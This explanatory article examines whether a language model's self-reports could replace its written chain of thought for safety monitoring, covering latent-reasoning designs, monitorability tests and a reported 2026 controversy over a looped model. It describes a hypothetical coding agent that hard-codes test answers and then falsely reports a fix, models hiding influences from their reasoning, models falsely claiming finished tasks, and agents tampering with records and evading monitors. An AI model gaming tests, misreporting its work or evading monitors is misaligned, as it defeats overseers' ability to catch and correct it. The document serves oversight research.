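# The evidence needed before a model's own reports could replace its written reasoning

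## What is written reasoning, and what would a model's own report replace?

Written reasoning, which researchers usually call chain of thought, is the text that a large language model produces for itself while it works towards an answer. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Faced with a hard problem, the current ones first write out their working, which can include partial results, plans and changes of mind, and only then answer or act. A monitor can read that working. (A monitor is a person or an automated system that reads a model's reasoning or actions and flags signs of misbehaviour.)

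Developers adopted written reasoning because it makes models more capable, and being able to read it was a side benefit. Some newer designs do more of their reasoning inside the network, without words. A developer using such a design might instead rely on a self-report, which is the model's own statement, given afterwards when asked, of how it reasoned or what it intended. Whether a self-report can replace written reasoning depends first on what the writing does for the model.

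### Why models write things down

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token is a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, the network converts all the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. The top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

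Each layer of the network does a vast amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the number of layers is fixed, so a single pass has the same number of sequential steps however hard the question is. Some problems need many such steps. For example, if a model has to square a number, take a remainder, and repeat this on the result fifty times, it needs each result before it can start on the next.

Models can get around the limit by writing. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working in a maths problem. The model does one step, writes the result, and reads it back as input for the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several leading labs, describes the text as working memory. Its argument is based on the direction in which information can move through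 a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. When the network processes a new word, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier words, but not what higher layers computed. Only the chosen word passes from the top layer back to the bottom, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can handle. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of T logical operations can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length adds little power, while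 one that grows in proportion to the length adds much more on sequential problems. These theorems describe what happens as problems get longer, not how much a particular model can do without written steps.

The working-memory argument also has two gaps, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. First, a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings, though training on human text makes the ordinary meanings the default. Second, a model doesn't need to write anything for a task it can complete in a single pass. It may still write out its reasoning on such tasks, but only because it tends to, and training can change that tendency.

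### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a network does in its internal numerical states without writing it in words. Researchers have built it in several ways, two of which matter most here.

In December 2024, a team at Meta published a design called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary model converts the numbers at the top of the stack into one word and feeds that word back in. Coconut feeds the numbers themselves back in as the next input, then returns to words for the answer. The team trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ordinary written solutions, replacing the written steps with silent ones a stage at a time. On grade-school maths problems, the model got 42.9% right with written steps, 34.1% with silent steps and 16.5% with neither. On logic puzzles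 that require search, it scored 97.0% with silent steps and 77.5% with written ones. It is doubtful how much of that lead came from the silent steps, since a model trained on the same schedule with no silent steps scored 95.5%. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, later cut the silent steps to zero when running a Coconut model on the same kind of puzzle, and its accuracy barely changed, apparently because the model had found a shortcut.

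A model with recurrent depth still produces words, but it does more computation before each one. It passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so engineers also call it a looped transformer. For *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a model with 3.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and only eight layers. Two layers take in the text, four form the loop and two turn the result into a word. The number of loops varied at random during training, which lets a user choose it afterwards, and scores on reasoning tests rose with more loops. Each extra loop requires a full pass through the shared layers, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, so the waiting time grows with the loop count. In the main version of the model, the loop starts afresh at every word. This rules out unwritten chains of reasoning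 of unlimited length, as Arike (2025) observes in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, a review of these designs. Arike worried more about an optional setting in which each word's loop starts from the final state of the previous word's loop. That setting makes the model behave much like Coconut, and it worked without further training. Press reports in September 2026 linked recurrent depth to GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models.

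### Counting the hidden steps

A developer choosing a design needs a number for how much work a model can do between words. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) provides one. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation steps a model can perform without passing through readable text. Each step combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps. The network can add them in pairs, then add the two sums.

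Their worked example is a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer takes two dependent steps, one to multiply and one to apply a simple function. The second takes four: one to multiply, two to add the four products, and one to apply the function. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to add, which brings the total to nine. If the network runs its second layer ten times before producing the output, the total becomes 2 + (10 × 4) + 3 = 45. The looped network therefore fits five times as many dependent steps between input and output with the same number of parameters.

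For full-size models, the number of layers is a fair proxy for opaque serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found a strong correlation between the two across openly released models. For a standard transformer with L layers, an internal state of d numbers and a text of S tokens, it estimates the depth as roughly L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. Doubling the number of layers, or running them all twice, therefore doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds one step per layer. Geiping and colleagues' eight-layer model, at 32 loops, has an effective depth of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers.

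The table applies the same counting to an imaginary network of 60 layers.

| What the 60-layer network does | Longest unreadable chain, in layers |
|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 words of reasoning, one per pass | 60 |
| Runs all its layers twice before each of 1,000 words | 120 |
| Feeds its internal state back for 1,000 silent steps, as Coconut does | 60,000 |

An ordinary network of 120 layers would also score 120, so by this measure a modest loop is no more opaque than an ordinary network with more layers. The silent chain in the last row has a score of a different order of magnitude.

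The count depends on what is judged readable. Google's DiffusionGemma produces a block of text by revising it over as many as 48 passes. If the intermediate versions count as readable, its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). If they do not, it is up to about 48 times as deep, though in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes. Sheffield and colleagues put DiffusionGemma among the high-depth designs because internal numbers pass from step to step alongside the text. Their version of the measure also deliberately ignores whether the text makes sense, so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. The depth therefore stays the same even if the written reasoning turns to gibberish during training. A model with low depth has to write in order to reason at length, but people may not be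 able to understand what it writes.

### Working notes and later accounts

Written reasoning and a self-report can both be a few sentences of plain English about how to solve a problem, but the model uses them differently.

A model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer. Cui and colleagues showed this clearly with a crude test, swamping the last piece of a model's reasoning with random noise just before it answered. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the reasoning was written. Most of the silent methods kept some accuracy, and one Coconut model still got around 20% of maths problems right, compared with 34% without the noise. A self-report describes work the model has already done or decided on, so the answer stays the same whether the report is right or wrong. The working-memory argument is therefore a reason to expect real reasoning in the written text, but not in the report.

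Training creates a second difference. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final result and not the written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues observe that the reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A self-report is itself an answer, so unless a developer specifically trains for accurate reports, training pushes it to look helpful and harmless, like everything else the model tells its users.

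Self-reports could fill some of the gaps in written reasoning, which sometimes leaves out important things. A monitor can ask about a point the written reasoning didn't mention, and a good report might describe computation that happened within a single forward pass and was never written down.

A developer might ask a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to repair a function that calculates delivery dates. The developer will accept the repair if it passes an automatic test that checks three orders. The agent cannot find the fault, so it adds three lines that return the expected dates for those three orders. The test passes, but the function is still broken.

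If the agent reasons in writing, a monitor sees both the new code and the reasoning behind it, including the failed attempts, a note of which dates the test expects, and the plan to supply them. Models that exploit a flaw like this often write openly that they are doing so, and Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example. The plan comes before the edit, so the monitor can block the edit or call in a person. The text also remains available for investigating incidents, which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, count as part of overseeing AI systems, along with audits before deployment and monitoring in operation. But this cheat is simple, and an agent able to plan it within a single pass might write nothing about it.

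If the agent's reasoning is entirely latent, the monitor has only the code, the test result and the agent's closing message that the function works. The three odd lines are a clue, but they would be easy to miss in a change of several thousand lines. Even a monitor that found them could not tell from the code whether the agent meant to cheat or believed the three orders were genuine exceptions.

The monitor could also ask the agent for a self-report on how it got the test to pass. The agent may describe the three lines and why it added them. It may lie and say that it repaired the fault. Or it may give a plausible but mistaken account, because nothing guarantees that a model can describe what its own layers computed. Checking the reply against the code will expose a false claim about what the agent changed, but the monitor has only the reply as evidence of what the agent intended. A developer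 could demand the report before the edit takes effect, which would restore the chance to intervene, but the monitor would still have nothing to check the stated intention against.

### Three different decisions

Proposals to use self-reports can mean three things, and they need very different amounts of proof.

A developer can use self-reports alongside written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues propose something similar, in which monitors question the agent. If the coding agent claims a genuine repair but its written reasoning shows a plan to fake one, the contradiction is a warning. The developer loses no information, and the main danger is that a reassuring reply makes the monitor read the reasoning less carefully.

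A developer can also use self-reports to cover reasoning that the model doesn't write down. A looped model still writes, but it does more computation between words. People disagree about how much reasoning would go unwritten as a result. In a comment on Arike's review, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that a model that can do more without writing won't necessarily write less. GPT-4 could presumably solve in one pass some problems that GPT-3.5 had to write out, but users then gave it harder problems, which it wrote out. Arike replied that among models of similar ability, developers should still prefer the one that can do least in a single pass, because it has less room to form a deceptive plan without writing it down. Even if a model writes as much as before, a self-report would have to account for the reasoning between the words, and developers could partly check that report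 against the surrounding text.

A developer can instead drop written reasoning and rely on self-reports. A coding agent built like Coconut would leave no written reasoning to read, so its self-report would be the only account in words of its reasons for acting.

A developer that relies on a model's self-reports, whether for all of its work or only for the parts where it writes no reasoning, needs evidence about how often those reports fail. Suppose the reports disclose nine cheats out of ten. If a monitor can also read the written reasoning, the reports are a useful second chance to catch cheats it missed. Without the written reasoning, the monitor has to find the tenth cheat in the code, because the model's report doesn't mention it.

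## What did researchers from the leading labs ask for in 2025, and what has happened since?

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues set out the working-memory argument and also asked developers to treat readable reasoning as something they could lose. Their paper had 41 authors, 22 of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Others worked at Meta, Amazon, the UK government's AI Security Institute and independent groups that study AI risks, such as METR and Redwood Research. Four more people endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit the labs to anything.

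They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In September 2026, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo publicly challenged Pachocki over whether OpenAI had started to give up readable reasoning.

### Why the reasoning might be readable, and how developers could lose it

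Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why written reasoning might be monitorable, meaning that a monitor can read it and identify things such as an intent to cheat. They call these reasons necessity and propensity.

The necessity argument is that on a hard enough task, a model has to write out its reasoning because it needs the text as working memory. This helps a monitor only if the model writes in ordinary language and the worst things it could do require long reasoning. The researchers think long reasoning is probably needed for sabotage, or for a model to copy itself out of its developer's control, because both take planning and concealment. They leave open whether the most serious harms in general require it. As people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work, some dangerous actions will take little thought. Even on a hard task, a model might write down only the innocent part of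 its reasoning.

Propensity is a model's habit of writing out its reasoning when it doesn't have to. Monitors have caught a good deal by reading such reasoning, including agents that wrote that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. But the habit is less dependable than necessity, because a model might drop it after learning that someone is reading, or because training rewarded brevity. The researchers could not tell how much of monitoring's success so far was due to necessity and how much to habit. The difference matters to a developer considering a new design, because a looped model can do more before it has to write, which weakens necessity. An ordinary transformer can also lose the habit without any change in design.

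They saw four ways in which monitorability could decline. One is that a model's written reasoning could drift away from readable English as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results rather than readable reasoning. Another is that training the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, could teach the model to write what its developer likes to read.

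Pressure can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. Over several generations of models, even using a monitor to find and close loopholes in training tasks could favour cheating that the monitor doesn't detect.

The last threat is a new architecture. The researchers cited Coconut and the looped model of Geiping and colleagues, and warned that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. The other three threats can develop gradually and unnoticed in existing architectures, but this one requires a developer to choose a different kind of network.

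### A request to weigh the choice

The authors made three recommendations to developers of leading models:

1. Develop evaluations of monitorability, and settle on standard ones that reveal when reasoning is monitorable enough.
2. Publish the results, with the methods and their limitations, in system cards. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities and safety tests.)
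3. Use the scores in decisions about training and deployment, together with evidence about how well the monitors work and how inclined the model is to misbehave.

The researchers gave examples of how a developer might use the scores. A developer with a new architecture that lacks monitorable reasoning "might consider whether to proceed", and document the decision in the system card if it deploys the model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. If training the reasoning directly made a model behave much better but slightly reduced monitorability, a developer might accept the reduction.

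These requests don't forbid latent reasoning, and they place very little burden of proof on a developer that wants to adopt it. A real burden of proof would require the developer to keep the old design until it had shown something specific about the new one. Korbak and colleagues ask the developer to think about the choice, then to write it down after deciding, but only if it deploys the model. A lab that kept a latent-reasoning model for its own research would arguably owe no record.

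The researchers thought it unclear what level of monitorability is sufficient for safety in a given domain, so they could hardly have set a threshold. Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a monitor is good enough. A monitor that raises many false alarms may be adequate where the developer can easily have the model try again, and one that does well on ordinary cases may fail against a model that is trying to evade it. A developer also can't show that self-reports are an adequate substitute for written reasoning until someone decides what level is sufficient.

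Korbak and colleagues also cautioned against firm commitments to protect written reasoning in its current form. They found it plausible, "though far from clear", that training the reasoning directly could make models much safer, and a lab that had promised never to do so would miss that benefit. This objection is fair against a promise about training but weaker against one about architecture, since a lab could keep building models that need to write out their reasoning and still train that reasoning. Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI by late 2025, wrote on X in September 2026 that the leading labs should jointly commit never to train a large recurrent model, or any other kind that can't be monitored.

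In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, came closer to setting a burden of proof. In *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), it advised developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". These methods try to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers, and the Forum judged that none yet met that condition. It also suggested that a developer might turn down a small gain in capability if it would make the model's reasoning much less legible. But the advice applies "all else equal", and the Forum added that other considerations could override it. The brief names only interpretability as a possible replacement and does not mention a model's own reports.

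Developers had meanwhile begun to act on the request for evaluations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced a suite of tests. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) examined controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning as instructed while still solving the task, and found that models struggle with it. This is good because a model that can't follow a simple instruction about how to word its reasoning probably can't disguise a plan in it either. Korbak (2025), in a November talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, had already given this weakness as one of two things that make monitoring possible, alongside necessity.

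Publication was less complete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful (matches what actually led to the answer), how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitors. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

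### Astra and the looped transformer

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim, the report came from one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. The technique was reportedly similar to the one in Geiping and colleagues' paper, so OpenAI appeared to be using one of the designs covered by the 2025 warning, which its chief scientist had signed.

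Looped models are commercially appealing because they could cost less. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, cites studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power, at a time when business customers were complaining about the cost of leading models.

Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had just led Redwood's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Losing the models' written reasoning "would have greatly undermined our investigation", Greenblatt wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* Greenblatt also noted that the agents had tried to tamper with the records of what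 they did. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that without readable reasoning, investigators would have to trust the AI's own account of what it had been thinking. That worry is strongest after an incident like this one, when the model giving the account is the one under investigation.

Many of the critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Kahn found several experts who feared that OpenAI would normalize the technique and that other companies would take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with "thoughtful technical specifications".

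Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Many people in the field evidently thought of it as a red line, although the 2025 authors had asked only for deliberation and a written record.

People inside OpenAI also disagreed about whether there should be such a line. Joshua Achiam argued that readable reasoning had always been too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, and that the field should not make a principle of preserving it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that it was fragile but called it "insane" to discard it before having something better. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation similarly replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is still useful and has no replacement. Achiam's point is a good reason to develop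 alternatives, but Marcus and Shavit have the stronger argument about timing, since they ask only that an alternative exist first.

### What "within a factor of two" means

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which the company released in 2023. Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", but did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth.

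Measured in layers, that is at most equivalent to running every layer twice, far less than a Coconut-style silent chain. Hashim reads the figure as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Raschka, who writes technical explainers on language models, argued that more recurrent passes may reduce how many words a model needs to write, but that a larger model would have the same effect. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another of the 2025 authors, was not too worried about a doubling, but thought the risk of a gradual move to many loops was very bad. Larsen called the clarification great news.

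It did not reassure everyone. Some thought a lab should not give up any monitorability for performance. Others wanted more detail than a ratio, particularly as OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model. When Hashim asked for more, OpenAI pointed back to Pachocki's post. Pachocki did say the company would share more about the architecture later.

The detail also matters for a technical reason. A transformer stores its work on earlier words to use later, and some looped designs save memory by having all the passes share one store. An early pass over a new word can then use what a late pass computed for a previous word, which is impossible in an ordinary transformer. Such a model could build a long hidden chain across many words while looping only twice at each, so the working-memory argument would no longer hold. OpenAI has not said whether Astra's passes share a store.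 Pachocki's figure may already count chains that run across words, but the wording is unclear.

### OpenAI's disclosure

Two days after the press report, OpenAI released Astra and disclosed that it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra wrote less than Sol, left out more of the evidence a monitor needs, and had far more control over what it wrote. Astra could also do much more without writing anything, about ten times as much on one measure from the UK AI Security Institute. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quoted Greenblatt as saying that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

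OpenAI deployed the model anyway. It argued mainly that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and that most of the bad monitoring results came from tests in which the company had told Astra to evade its monitors. It also extended automated monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates software tools. The argument about Astra's behaviour is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from reading reasoning that had become less informative. On 9 September OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

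OpenAI followed the 2025 recommendations fairly well. It had built evaluations, it published unflattering results at length, and it weighed them against other evidence before deploying. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that the EU's code of practice turns this reporting from a request into a filing to the bloc's AI Office. However, outsiders learned about the loop from an anonymous source. That might have happened even if OpenAI had fully followed the recommendation to document a new architecture, because the recommendation covers designs without monitorable reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is still partly monitorable. A developer could move to latent reasoning in small steps, none of which would require a written justification.

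OpenAI made one promise about the future, that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. This resembles a burden of proof, but as Gizmodo observed, OpenAI did not explain how it might define the limit. The promise also gives no one else a say in whether OpenAI has passed it.

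### Did greater ability cause the fall?

OpenAI mostly attributes the fall to Astra being more capable. According to The Deep View's *Why Astra's opacity problem could force a pause*, the company said that Astra solves problems in fewer steps and doesn't need to write out every thought on simpler tasks. Korbak, who had been investigating the cause at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture changes and direct training on the reasoning.

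Critics had several reasons to doubt that greater ability fully explained the fall. It was larger than the trend across earlier models would predict. Controllability also rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which OpenAI noted had not happened with previous models, and greater ability alone would not obviously explain why the same kind of training now had a different effect. Astra also had a new architectural feature, of a kind that lets a model do more computation before it writes.

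The system card's wording does not resolve this last doubt. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. But it also reports that controllability rose together with the ability to work without writing, which a loop would be expected to increase. So the loop might have contributed to the fall by increasing that ability, a route the statement does not cover.

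OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, but the 2025 paper also warned about indirect pressure. Direct grading can also happen by accident, as Anthropic has disclosed it did in its own training. Another possibility is that Astra learned from its training text, which now includes much discussion of labs monitoring written reasoning.

OpenAI could still be right despite these doubts. It has data that its critics lack, and an unusual result can have an ordinary cause. The cleanest test, which only OpenAI could run for Astra, would be to train two versions of the model that differ only in the loop and compare how well a monitor can read them.

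OpenAI's explanation, if correct, is the more worrying one, because a developer can remove a loop or stop grading the reasoning but is unlikely to make its models less capable. Written reasoning would become less informative with each generation, whatever architecture developers chose. Korbak and colleagues described a developer deciding whether to adopt a design without readable reasoning, but on OpenAI's account, a developer could come to depend on other evidence without making that decision.

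### Pachocki's account of what comes next

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explained why OpenAI had relied so heavily on written reasoning. Developers have no good theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, so they have to check how it does, and OpenAI's "primary bet" has been to read the reasoning. The company tries not to supervise the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki gives this as the main reason OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, since showing it publicly would have created pressure to clean it up.

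But Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so the distinction between what it trains and what it leaves alone has become less clear. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they are becoming much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

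The first of these weakens OpenAI's assurance about Astra. If supervised messages and unsupervised reasoning are hard to separate, training on the messages could shape the reasoning even if no one grades it directly. The other two correspond to the two supports Korbak described in the November talk. A model that can manipulate its reasoning no longer struggles to suppress information, and one that can do more without written reasoning has less need for it.

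Pachocki does not think the decline is inevitable. OpenAI hopes to find ways to improve monitorability, partly by understanding how its training objectives interact. It also wants to combine reading the written reasoning with activation monitoring, in which an automated monitor uses the network's internal numbers. Pachocki's example of a monitor with direct access to those numbers is "confessions", OpenAI's name for self-reports that it trains a model to write after answering, admitting where it broke the rules. A confession presumably counts as having direct access because the same network did the work and wrote the confession.

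Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress, and wants safety standards that outside bodies could enforce. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, also called for auditing methods that go beyond models' written reasoning.

OpenAI has not proposed that self-reports should fully replace written reasoning. Astra still writes its reasoning, and OpenAI's monitors read it together with the model's actions. Pachocki presents confessions as an addition. The system card is more open-ended. In it, OpenAI commits to keeping its models monitorable, but notes that this "need not be via CoT monitoring" and could instead involve activation monitoring, confessions or a combination of methods. On that wording, confessions could one day partly replace written reasoning, but OpenAI did not specify how accurate they would have to be first.

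## How much does written reasoning reveal, and is it getting less reliable?

A model's self-report should reveal at least as much as the written reasoning it would replace. To check this, a developer has to know how much a monitor learns from the written reasoning. OpenAI's December 2025 test suite, which has 13 evaluations and 24 test environments, measures this.

The suite tests monitorability rather than faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain the difference with long multiplication. A model that has learned 2 × 2 = 4 may skip that step in its working, so the text is not a complete record of the computation, but a monitor that has also learned it can still follow the working. Reasoning can also be complete but unintelligible to the monitor. OpenAI therefore checks whether a monitor can correctly answer a particular question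 about what the model did. The same check suits self-reports, because a report could leave out a great deal and still contain enough to answer the question that matters.

### Three kinds of test

To grade a monitor, experimenters need to know the truth about the model's behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues establish it in three ways.

In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model's answers change. For example, they give the model a medical case with and without the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. If the model chooses that diagnosis much more often when the patient suggests it, the suggestion must have influenced some of the answers, and the monitor should find signs of this.

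A process test uses problems with only a few ways to reach the right answer. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travelled and how long it lived. Experts listed three ways to solve it, each relying on particular results from relativity. A model that gets the answer right almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should be able to find at least one in the reasoning.

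In an outcome-property test, the result reveals the behaviour. For example, experimenters might set a coding task that requires a running time no honest solution can achieve. If the model's code passes the automatic checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

In each case the researchers vary what the monitor can see. It gets the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything.

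### How the score works

The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags (the true positive rate) multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears (the true negative rate). A monitor that catches 90 of 100 cheats and clears 95 of 100 honest runs scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Flagging cases by coin toss would score about 0.25, and flagging everything would score zero.

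Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because models cheat at different rates. If a model cheats in two runs out of a hundred, a monitor that never flags anything is 98% accurate, but it scores zero here because it catches no cheating.

But the score treats both kinds of error alike. A monitor that catches 95 cheats and clears 90 honest runs also scores 0.855, although it misses only half as many cheats as the first. Guan and colleagues say that in safety-critical uses, catching the behaviour matters most, provided false alarms stay manageable. A developer that wants to rely on self-reports should therefore publish the two rates separately.

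Intervention tests need an adjustment because experimenters can't tell which answers the intervention affected. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question that has four options and a planted hint. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, the model follows it 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 85% of the time (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25). The experimenters see only the 25% and the 85%. They can be sure that the hint caused at least the 60-point difference, which is 60 of every 85 times the model picks that option, or about 71%.

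A monitor that flags 71% of those answers gets a perfect detection score. But the hint actually determined 80 of every 85, so this monitor would miss at least a quarter of the cases it should catch. The error is smaller if the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, and Guan and colleagues recommend designing tests that way.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) makes the same adjustment, but its score for these tests leaves out the true negative rate, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

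### What monitors gain from the reasoning

OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors did much better with the reasoning than with only the actions and final answers. The reasoning alone was more useful than the actions alone, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitors generally scored low when they saw only actions or very short reasoning.

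Results published with *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* suggest how much seeing the reasoning can help a monitor. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each monitored the same test cases, which apparently came from a set of sabotage tests. With the false-alarm rate set at 1.5%, both caught 99% of the bad cases when they could see the reasoning and the actions. When they could see only the actions, GPT-5.5 caught 56% and Astra 54%. On OpenAI's score, they got about 0.98 with the reasoning and 0.53 to 0.55 without it. The monitors had to answer without writing any reasoning of their own, so a monitor that could reason first might catch more from the actions alone.

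The reasoning was less revealing on some of OpenAI's tests. In one set, tools failed or the task lacked essential information, and models sometimes claimed to have finished anyway. Such a lie takes little planning, and Guan and colleagues found cases in which the text contained no sign of it. Monitors also scored very low on Scruples, which tests whether they can recognize that a model has sided with a user in a personal dispute to please them. OpenAI used only its own models as monitors, which might have made its models look better in comparisons with others.

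The score leaves out some uses of written reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra openly considered that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when set to reason for longer. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence either way. Without the reasoning, Apollo would have had much less reason to doubt those rates.

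OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, including "Did you do something sketchy?" The questions helped monitors, but they helped more when the monitors could also read the reasoning the model wrote before replying. OpenAI took this to mean that models are not forthcoming in what they tell the user. A self-report is this kind of reply, so if a developer validates self-reports while the monitor can still read the reasoning behind them, the results will overstate how well the reports work alone.

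### What models leave out

The best-known evidence that written reasoning omits things that influenced a model's answer comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Chen and colleagues. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's suggestion, and others involved information the model shouldn't have had. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

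Those rates are poor, but the test was hard for written reasoning because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. Guan and colleagues describe hinted questions of this kind as simple and unrealistic. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether written reasoning would reveal a long act of sabotage, but it is strong evidence that a monitor shouldn't treat a model's failure to mention an influence as proof that there was none.

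Astra showed the same weakness on a more realistic task. In the medical test with the patient's guess, the guess shifted Astra's diagnoses, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent case for the answer. Most of Astra's other omissions became rarer when it wrote more, but this one persisted. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A model's final answer can therefore sometimes reveal an influence that its reasoning obscures.

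*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates out the cases in which a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer, and shows that monitoring can fail there too. A model that has to write out its reasoning can still omit the one factor the monitor is looking for. This counts against the objection that hints are a special case and that a model can't leave out reasoning it needs.

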